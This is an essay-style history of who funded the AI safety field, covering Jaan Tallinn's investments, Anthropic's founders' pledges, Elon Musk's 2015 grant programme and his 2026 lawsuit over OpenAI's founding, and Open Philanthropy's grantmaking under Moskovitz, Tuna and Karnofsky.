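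The title of the Forbes article may give Anthropic slightly too much credit for Tallinn's wealth. Kahn cites an estimate that he was already worth $900 million in 2019, and Semafor called him a billionaire in 2023, long before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

Tallinn had doubts about the investment from the start. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety but also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI who had written about how fields grow, because he wanted someone who shared his worries.

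By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI labs he had funded signed it. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that developers could use to train new models.

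### A field that produces its own donors

Anthropic's seven co-founders may soon give away far more than Tallinn ever has. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the company's filing to show that each holds about 240 million shares and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion at that price. One per cent of this would be more than twenty times what Tallinn gave in 2024.

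Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company itself has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, at a rate of three to one for longer-serving staff. One estimate, based on a share price of $95, puts the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matches at a further $53 billion.

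Nobody yet knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and the company may spend some of its fund on the effects of AI on jobs. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the co-founders' new wealth, says that observers expect huge sums to go to effective altruist causes, with the dangers of advanced AI foremost among them. But Amodei says he does not consider himself an effective altruist. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November.

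Anthropic complicates the donor-centred account, in which the money comes from outside the field. Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz first got rich from other businesses, then spent some of the money on AI safety. With Anthropic, the worry about AI came before the fortune. People who cared about safety started the company, and donors to the field financed it, including Moskovitz, another early investor. Anthropic shares may now pay for much of the field's future work. The interest in charity also came before the fortune. Pollard repeats a story that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, bonded as doctoral students over which causes do the most good.

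A defender of the donor-centred account could argue that Tallinn and Amodei might never have met if Thiel and others had not kept MIRI going. That is possible, and the reversal does not change the history before 2021, when the field had no fortunes of its own. The field did not create the new wealth alone, either. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023, and public investors presumably value the company mainly for what it can earn from Claude. Still, the reversal makes "outside donors" a poor description of the people likely to fund AI safety from now on.

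### The conflict of interest

Someone who intends to give away Anthropic shares still has a reason to want a high share price, because it gives them more to donate. As Canelakes notes, the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matches all consist of stock. A research group that depended on such gifts could lose income by persuading a government to restrict Anthropic, and its staff would realise this even if nobody threatened them. Some of Tallinn's grants already go to groups that assess AI companies. In 2025 his fund recommended $548,000 for METR, which monitors what AI models can do.

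In 2018, Tallinn said he supported almost only nonprofits, because anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other. But he had sometimes been both donor and investor. Kahn reports that Tallinn gave about $750,000 in cryptocurrency to Faculty, a London AI company, for research on making AI fair and explainable, while his investment firm owned almost 9 per cent of the company.

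Tallinn doesn't behave like a man protecting an investment. His fund supports MIRI, which wants the most advanced AI development to stop. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). If governments acted on his advice, he could lose a great deal of money. *Suosnivač Skypea i ulagač u AI* (Koprek, 2026), a Croatian newspaper article, reports his warning that humanity could die out within the next few years.

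This is good evidence that Tallinn is sincere, but it doesn't show that his investments made AI safer. Investing to displace careless investors works only if it keeps them out, and Anthropic went on to raise money from a wide range of investors. Tallinn seems to accept this, since he says the plan failed.

The reply is weaker for the co-founders, who run the company and have not decided who will receive their money. The filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Donors can also keep the votes attached to shares they give away. Lichtenberg found that Amodei still votes the 4.6 million shares he has put into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity. The co-founders could answer much of the objection by irrevocably funding independent critics of Anthropic.

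## Elon Musk's grants, publicity and claim to have founded OpenAI

Elon Musk made the dangers of AI famous, paid for the first grant programme intended to draw mainstream academics into AI safety, and co-founded OpenAI. In April 2026 he told a jury in Oakland, California, that he had come up with OpenAI's idea and name, recruited its key people and provided its first money. Even if all of that were true, founding a laboratory is different from creating the field of AI safety.

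### The warnings

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind contributed to Musk's public worry about AI. In a 2017 Vanity Fair article, Maureen Dowd described a conversation between the two men when Hassabis visited the SpaceX rocket factory near Los Angeles. Musk told him that settling other planets was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that his own project, superintelligent AI, was more important. Musk said this was one reason to settle Mars, since people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there.

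In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson dates the meeting to 2012 and says Hassabis raised the danger of AI, as another disaster to add to Musk's reasons for leaving Earth. By this account, Musk got the worry from a man who was building the technology. But Musk's lawyer told the jury that Musk had been concerned since college about computers becoming smarter than people, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because Musk could have had a passing concern as a student and only later thought it worth spending money on. Soon after the meeting, he invested in DeepMind, which Thiel already backed.

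Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He was insistent in private too, and testified that his brother asked him to stop bringing up AI at parties because it was "a buzzkill".

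Musk publicized arguments about AI risk that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already made, and he sent people to Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. He brought the arguments to an audience that no philosopher could have reached. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* points out that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015.

Famous backers did not make everyone take the subject seriously. Lashinsky (2015), in the Fortune article *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, asked readers whether they feared the rule of intelligent machines and answered "Me neither." Research organisers also had to distance themselves from more lurid accounts of the danger. When the Future of Life Institute announced its first grants in the week a new *Terminator* film opened, its president, Max Tegmark, said the Terminator scenario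 distracted from the real issues. Eleven years later, Musk told a court that he wanted to avoid "a Terminator outcome".

### The $10 million grant programme

In January 2015 Musk attended a conference on AI held by the Future of Life Institute in Puerto Rico. The institute also issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. On 15 January CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded and Musk advised, announced that Musk had given $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work. This was about six times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI over a decade.

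Musk said he was giving the money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important and he agreed with them. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* likewise credits the letter with moving him to act. He had already been warning about the danger for months, so the letter can't have convinced him of that, but it may have convinced him that respectable scientists would do the work if somebody paid for it. This is decent evidence for the ideas-first account, although it comes from a press release by the organisation that issued the letter.

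The institute then invited proposals, offering about $6 million in the first wave for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. AI experts reviewed the first round, and a panel met in late June to choose among the finalists. Musk had set the $6 million cap and required the institute to spend $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, noted that the panel could hardly spend the whole budget if it funded any project lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy also thought that good proposals would miss out, so it added $1,186,000, which is why the announcement referred to $11 million when Musk had given $10 million.

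Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won, sharing about $7 million. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy and policy. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to align the interests of superintelligent systems with human values. Paul Christiano, who later became known for training AI on human feedback, proposed systems that would act as a human operator would have if one had been involved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Owain Evans led projects on how machines might learn what people value.

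Several other winners were already leaders in AI and didn't need a new field to make their names. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Manuela Veloso was a past president, and Francesca Rossi was president of the organisation behind AI's main international conference. Their topics were often closer to ordinary computer science. Dietterich wanted systems that behave cautiously in situations their designers hadn't anticipated, and Veloso wanted robots that could explain their decisions. The panel also funded work on the economics of AI and on human control of weapons.

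Before the programme, people worried about superintelligence worked mainly at MIRI, Bostrom's institute and a few other small places. Open Philanthropy called the field "nascent" and described the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. Professors curious about the subject could now apply for a grant and point to eminent colleagues who had also applied.

The effect on the academic field is harder to judge. In a review written a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy repeated the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He rated nine more as promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. But eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would probably have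 done something similar anyway, and Dewey thought some of the six policy projects might also have gone ahead without the programme. He had low confidence in these judgements, and he had helped to run the programme.

The review also raised the concern that some researchers may have described their existing work as safety research to get the money, then carried on as before. If so, the count of 43 papers overstates how much the grants changed. The programme also funded little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the progress in AI since. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants were part of the reason, since reviewers had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew.

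Some of the later influence came more from the open letter than from Musk's money. An official at the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. The grants may have had their largest effect through the people they brought together. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel, Christiano won a grant, and Jacob Steinhardt received one for a summer school. A year later, the three wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three other researchers. They were already interested in the subject, but Musk's programme gave them reasons to work together.

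The strongest case for crediting Musk with helping to create a research field rests on his grants. He gave academics early money for this work, on a larger scale than anyone had offered before, and let other people choose the researchers.

### Who started OpenAI

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, eleven months after the gift. Musk left its board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission for profit. Both sides spent a good deal of time on who had started OpenAI, though that was never the legal question. Musk testified that he "came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people", taught them everything he knew and provided all the initial funding.

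Musk traced the idea for OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. In Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. According to Musk, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk said he then looked for the opposite of Google and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

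In the emails, Altman plays at least as large a part in founding OpenAI as Musk. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a five-part plan covering the mission, the first staff, a building and a governing group of five that would include Musk, Bill Gates and Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

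Brockman had a similar plan at about the same time. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Brockman told Altman he was thinking of doing "an AI thing", and Altman said he was too. They discussed it at a dinner in Menlo Park, where Musk arrived an hour late. "I came up with the idea" is therefore a poor description of a plan that several people were forming together. This doesn't show that Altman or Brockman thought of it before Musk, who could easily have talked about such a lab without writing it down. Musk said he would have started a nonprofit with or without them.

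It is uncertain who came up with the name "OpenAI". In the November 2015 exchange summarised in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk suggested "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind, and Altman suggested "Axon" or something related to the computer scientist Alan Turing. Neither man mentioned "OpenAI" there. Musk has a firmer claim to the mission statement, since the published opening stayed close to his draft. He also insisted that the lab be independent of Y Combinator. He later went to court to defend the lab's nonprofit form, but on 20 November, in a message reproduced by OpenAI, he wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

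The witnesses' accounts of recruitment differed mostly in emphasis. The most sought-after recruit was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) records his testimony that he turned down $6 million a year there. Musk said that he was "instrumental" in recruiting Sutskever and that Page never spoke to him again. According to Brockman, as reported by Local News Matters, Sutskever kept agreeing and then wavering until he sent Brockman a final yes by text message just before the launch. On 11 December Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", so Musk was not the one who secured his final agreement. But Musk offered that day to telephone anyone who seemed unsure, and a call from him would presumably have helped a new lab with no results to recruit.

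Musk's contacts also helped OpenAI get computing power. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI one of the company's first AI supercomputers, and Huang promised to make sure it got one. Musk also took credit for bringing in Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

### The money and the pledge

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk hardest on his donations. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes Savitt asking repeatedly whether Musk had given anywhere near the $1 billion he had pledged. Musk avoided the question until the judge told him to answer it, and then said that "in strict monetary terms" he had contributed $38 million. In a 2023 post on X, which he owns, he had put the figure at $100 million.

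Musk replied that he had also given his ideas and his reputation. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) reports that he valued his whole contribution, including these, at more than $100 million. Nobody can check this figure, but Musk is right that he gave more than money, and Altman conceded much of this. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman calls Musk a "critical contributor" with a lot of "brand value", and says people doubted whether OpenAI could raise money after Musk left.

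The pledge shows how Musk's reputation worked. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, suggested $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not. Newspapers repeated the figure. The billion was therefore a joint target that Musk had offered to guarantee, although Savitt's question made it sound more like a personal gift. The distinction doesn't help Musk much. According to OpenAI (2024), other donors gave the nonprofit more than $90 million and Musk gave less than $45 million, so honouring the guarantee in full would have cost him roughly $900 million. The promise was still of some use on the day he made it, because the founders were trying to hire people whom Google could pay far more.

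Musk provided most of OpenAI's initial funding, but not all of it. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, calls him the primary funder and reports that he gave $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Altman testified that he himself put in $3.75 million at the start, and Musk told Huang in 2016 that the lab was "funded by me and a few others".

Musk stopped giving during a fight over control of OpenAI. In 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing. Musk wanted a majority stake at first and the right to appoint more directors than anyone else. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that this could give him absolute power over AGI, the outcome they had founded the lab to prevent. By then he had told his money manager to withhold the usual quarterly $5 million. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. *All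 of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* lists Hoffman among the major donors, along with Moskovitz's foundation, which gave through Open Philanthropy, and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve.

OpenAI therefore survived the loss of its largest donor in its second year, though Altman recalled running it "on a shoestring". Musk's claim that OpenAI would not exist without him is plausible for 2015 and 2016, when his name and money helped it hire. He is much less responsible for what it became, and when he left he told his colleagues that their chance of success was zero.

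### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit barred two of his claims, and the third failed because it depended on one of them (Field, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* identifies the two as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The third was that Microsoft had helped in the breach. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who agreed with the jury and dismissed the case. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

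To apply the time limit, jurors had only to decide that, more than three years before he sued, Musk knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of. They didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether his donations came with enforceable conditions, or whether, as OpenAI argued, he had behaved badly himself by hiring away its staff. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

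They also did not decide who founded OpenAI. Nobody in the courtroom denied that Musk was a co-founder, and he could have won every claim without proving that he thought of the lab first. He lost, but the outcome is not evidence for or against his account of 2015. The emails and testimony do support giving him a large share of the credit, alongside Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

### From founding OpenAI to founding AI safety

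Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk cast himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman's plans for OpenAI did include such a mission. His June 2015 plan made safety "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

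Safety was still one aim among several, and the public heard less about it. In the opening paragraphs they drafted for the announcement, Musk and Altman promised to benefit humanity, spread AI widely and ignore financial returns, but did not mention safety. The articles of incorporation, as Field quotes them, state that the lab's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and that the lab "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely.

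OpenAI's founders feared that one company or person, most likely Google or Hassabis, would control AGI. They wanted to give many people access to it, so that others with similarly capable systems would hold any bad actor in check. Wider access doesn't solve the separate problem of AI alignment, because a system that pursues the wrong goals is dangerous no matter who owns it.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular among rationalists, published "Should AI Be Open?". He argued that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. A correspondent sent Musk the essay in January 2016 and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied to the other founders that the lab should become less open as it got closer to AGI and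 that sharing its science was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup."

Less openness answers Alexander's objection, but not the objection that OpenAI sped up a race. Altman reasoned that AI was coming anyway, so it was better for a careful nonprofit to build it than to leave the work to Google. This is close to Tallinn's reason for investing in AI companies, and it has the same weakness. Google kept building AI, and OpenAI led to two more competitors when people who left it started Anthropic and Musk started xAI. In emails from 2016 to 2018, Musk repeatedly expressed alarm that DeepMind was ahead and that OpenAI lacked urgency.

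Russell testified at the trial, as an expert witness for Musk, that the enormous rewards for reaching AGI first may make safety "a secondary consideration", and that each company feels it has to be in the race. He agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if his companies were building AGI. Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI. The judge remarked that it was ironic that Musk had started a company in the field whose risks his lawyers wanted to describe.

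OpenAI employed safety researchers, several of whom did influential work there, and Anthropic's founders learned their trade there. Working out who sent which email in 2015 can't settle whether the lab's founding was good for the field, because that depends on what the field needed. Someone who thinks alignment research needs access to the most capable models could count the founding as a benefit on balance, while someone who thinks the field mainly needed time would count it among the worst things that happened to the field.

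The dates show that Musk did not create the AI safety field by founding OpenAI. When OpenAI began, the Singularity Institute was fifteen years old, Bostrom's book had been out for more than a year, and 37 teams were already spending Musk's grants. His earlier support for the field gives him a stronger claim to have helped create it than founding OpenAI does.

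## Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and grantmaking by professional staff

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have paid for more AI safety work than Thiel, Tallinn and Musk combined. They relied on professional staff to find good uses for their fortune, and the staff chose AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the staff, had publicly argued against funding the Singularity Institute before he made AI a priority.

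### How the money reaches a researcher

In December 2010 the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that they had a lot of money and no fixed ideas about where it should go. Most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much. They have since given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. Open Philanthropy does the research and chooses the grants.

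Open Philanthropy's staff first chose whole fields, using the usual effective altruist criteria. They then wanted at least one person who knew each field well enough to find grants in it. Open Philanthropy describes an early procedure in which a programme officer who liked a project gathered the basic facts and asked senior staff for permission to express "strong interest". This spared applicants from working on proposals that had no chance. The officer then settled the details with the applicant, and Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve the grant.

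By March 2017 the organisation had adopted a "50/40/10" rule. Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. Up to 40 per cent more could go to grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and the officer could spend the last 10 per cent with only basic checks. Tuna, one of the two donors, therefore approved grants while accepting that she might not agree with up to half of them.

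Since mid-2015, most of the money has come from donor-advised funds. The outside institutions that hold these funds can legally refuse a grant, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that over 99 per cent of recommended grants eventually go through. Internal approval has also become lighter, and a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the investigator. The couple hold formal power through the board of the company that employs the grantmakers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the four-member board and Moskovitz is also a member.

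### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about the dangers of AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that the people who told him about Yudkowsky's views belonged to a circle that later became part of effective altruism. Two of them, Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, also pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good.

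He took the subject seriously early on. In a post published by GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit, but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to donate.

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why in an essay on LessWrong. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built what it believed to be a friendly superintelligence, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

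Karnofsky's other main objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he had already discussed with Tallinn in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). He called this kind a "tool" and gave the name "agent" to a system that carries out its own plans. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a superhuman AI could work the same way, by calculating the best action and explaining it to people. He thought the institute might even be adding to the danger by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, and he concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than giving.

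Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in print. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool does little to make it safe, because designing a safe tool is not much easier than designing a safe agent. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's plan without understanding it and cause something they never wanted. Yudkowsky also said the institute had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money to take risks. Karnofsky later named the institute's better management as one of his reasons for changing his mind, so the early donors may have helped win over the largest later one.

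Much of Karnofsky's scepticism rested on the assumption that any important subject would have qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had good arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He came to think that their colleagues had no particular refutation of the danger, and were mostly uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious.

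The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he himself had made. The Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden objections.

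Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's case. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also pictured a tool that would show its reasoning, but deep learning produced systems whose reasoning was very hard to inspect.

He then worried that he was too late, because Musk had just given $10 million and the field might not need another donor. A brief investigation by Open Philanthropy listed technical research, education, and work on law, ethics, economics and policy as things a philanthropist could still pay for. Over the following year, his team helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants and commissioned a survey of the field from Daniel Dewey.

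The decision became public in two papers in the spring of 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of such AI being developed within 20 years at 10 per cent or more and made the risks a major priority. He was committing senior staff time more than money, because few projects were ready for a large grant. The main aim was to get more people, especially those with technical training, to think about the problem.

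Karnofsky's team had asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoken to 25. It found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky also acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber", since his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community already thought the cause important. That is a fair worry about a decision that would shape a whole field, though slightly weaker because he had known many of these people since 2007 and spent years disagreeing with them.

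### Who deserves the credit

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle supplied the arguments, Karnofsky decided to fund the work, and Moskovitz and Tuna provided the money. The donors were less enthusiastic than some of the others involved. Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. She was glad that others were working on AI safety but "didn't fully feel the urgency". Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he initially doubted the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

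Moskovitz and Tuna had set up an organisation that could lead them into causes they wouldn't have chosen, which is hard to reconcile with a story about billionaires spreading their private fears. Tuna says, "We relied on judgment calls from people we trusted". Their willingness to fund those causes was a real contribution, because many rich people would not have done so. They also kept funding AI safety for seven years before ChatGPT made the subject familiar.

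The ideas-first account does not fully fit the staff either. Karnofsky changed his mind partly because of a conference held by an institute that Tallinn had helped to found and fund, so other donors' money helped the arguments reach him.

Berger lists among Coefficient's achievements that, beginning in 2015, "we jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". This is a reasonable claim about the field's growth but not about its origins, since MIRI and Musk's grants came first. Longterm Wiki credits Karnofsky with turning AI safety from a fringe academic interest into a well-funded field. Coefficient's staff also credit Claire Zabel, Muehlhauser and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked on these problems for years before most people noticed them.

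Moskovitz has played a less visible role. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* says he at first left the giving to professional staff and later spoke up more about AI. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When he announced in 2025 that he would step down as chief executive of Asana, he said he planned to spend more time on philanthropy and AI safety.

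### The grants

In 2017 Open Philanthropy funded two organisations with very different approaches. In March it announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, mainly to gain influence there. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he hoped to improve its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky had thought in 2012 that MIRI would do better with less money, but in October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, citing a very positive review of some of its mathematics by a leading machine learning researcher.

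University centres gave the subject a place in academia. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown. The staff's guidelines were to consider which organisations a field should have and look for any that were missing, and they particularly wanted to fill these gaps.

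Berger says that because the field was so small, the early money went mainly to research centres and training programmes, with a lot of freedom for the people who ran them. Dewey, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, conceded that growing the field might not be the right strategy, but said it at least gave the funder something to measure.

Berger's favourite example is MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. It began as a side project by students connected with Stanford, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019. It had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes several groups a year, each of around 100 people, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full time in AI safety and security. MATS isn't typical, since a funder picks its most successful grants for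 an annual letter, but it shows how a modest grant to students can help build a programme that trains staff for companies and government institutes.

The newest grants are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after his first conversation with the funder.

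The same document and Berger's letter give recent yearly totals.

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Technical safety research alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | No figure yet |

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Coefficient then committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its staff say they are moving quickly because transformative AI may be only a few years away. They also expect many new donations from people made rich by AI, and want organisations to be large enough to use the money well.

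Estimates for earlier years depend on what the compiler counts. Longterm Wiki repeats an outside estimate of $336 million for 2017 to 2024, which looks low because Coefficient's figure for 2024 alone is half that.

### The stake in Anthropic

Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic from his early investment into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, they can no longer profit from those shares. But the wiki also describes the stake as part of a larger holding, which it puts at between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of the company, a very rough estimate.

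The transfer removes a private interest in a high share price but leaves a charitable one, as with the pledges by Anthropic's founders.

The other ties to Anthropic are personal. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that Anthropic has shown a company can be both competitive and focused on safety. He also thinks that if everyone worried about AI left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, because others would eagerly take their place.

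Many people in the field now disagree with him. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that some prominent safety researchers broke openly with Anthropic before it went public in November 2026. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic answered that it remains true to its original vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety. The dispute is awkward for Coefficient because its donors helped to finance Anthropic and its former leader works there, while some potential grant applicants consider the company a menace.

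### Dependence on one funder

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of who pays for the field, puts Coefficient's giving in 2025 at about $400 million. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, moved about $60 million, and Tallinn's fund gave $35 million. By the *Bulletin*'s figures, Coefficient supplied a little over 70 per cent of the total. This share is rough because some money appears under two funders, and the total excludes governments' and AI companies' own spending on safety.

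When one organisation is this large, its opinions about research constrain what researchers can do. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical team decided that the field now had enough useful lines of research but lacked money and people. It published a detailed list of the topics it wanted to fund, and its spending on technical research more than tripled that year. Berger admits that the team had been slow to get started. Researchers elsewhere could do little about the delay, since nobody else had a comparable budget.

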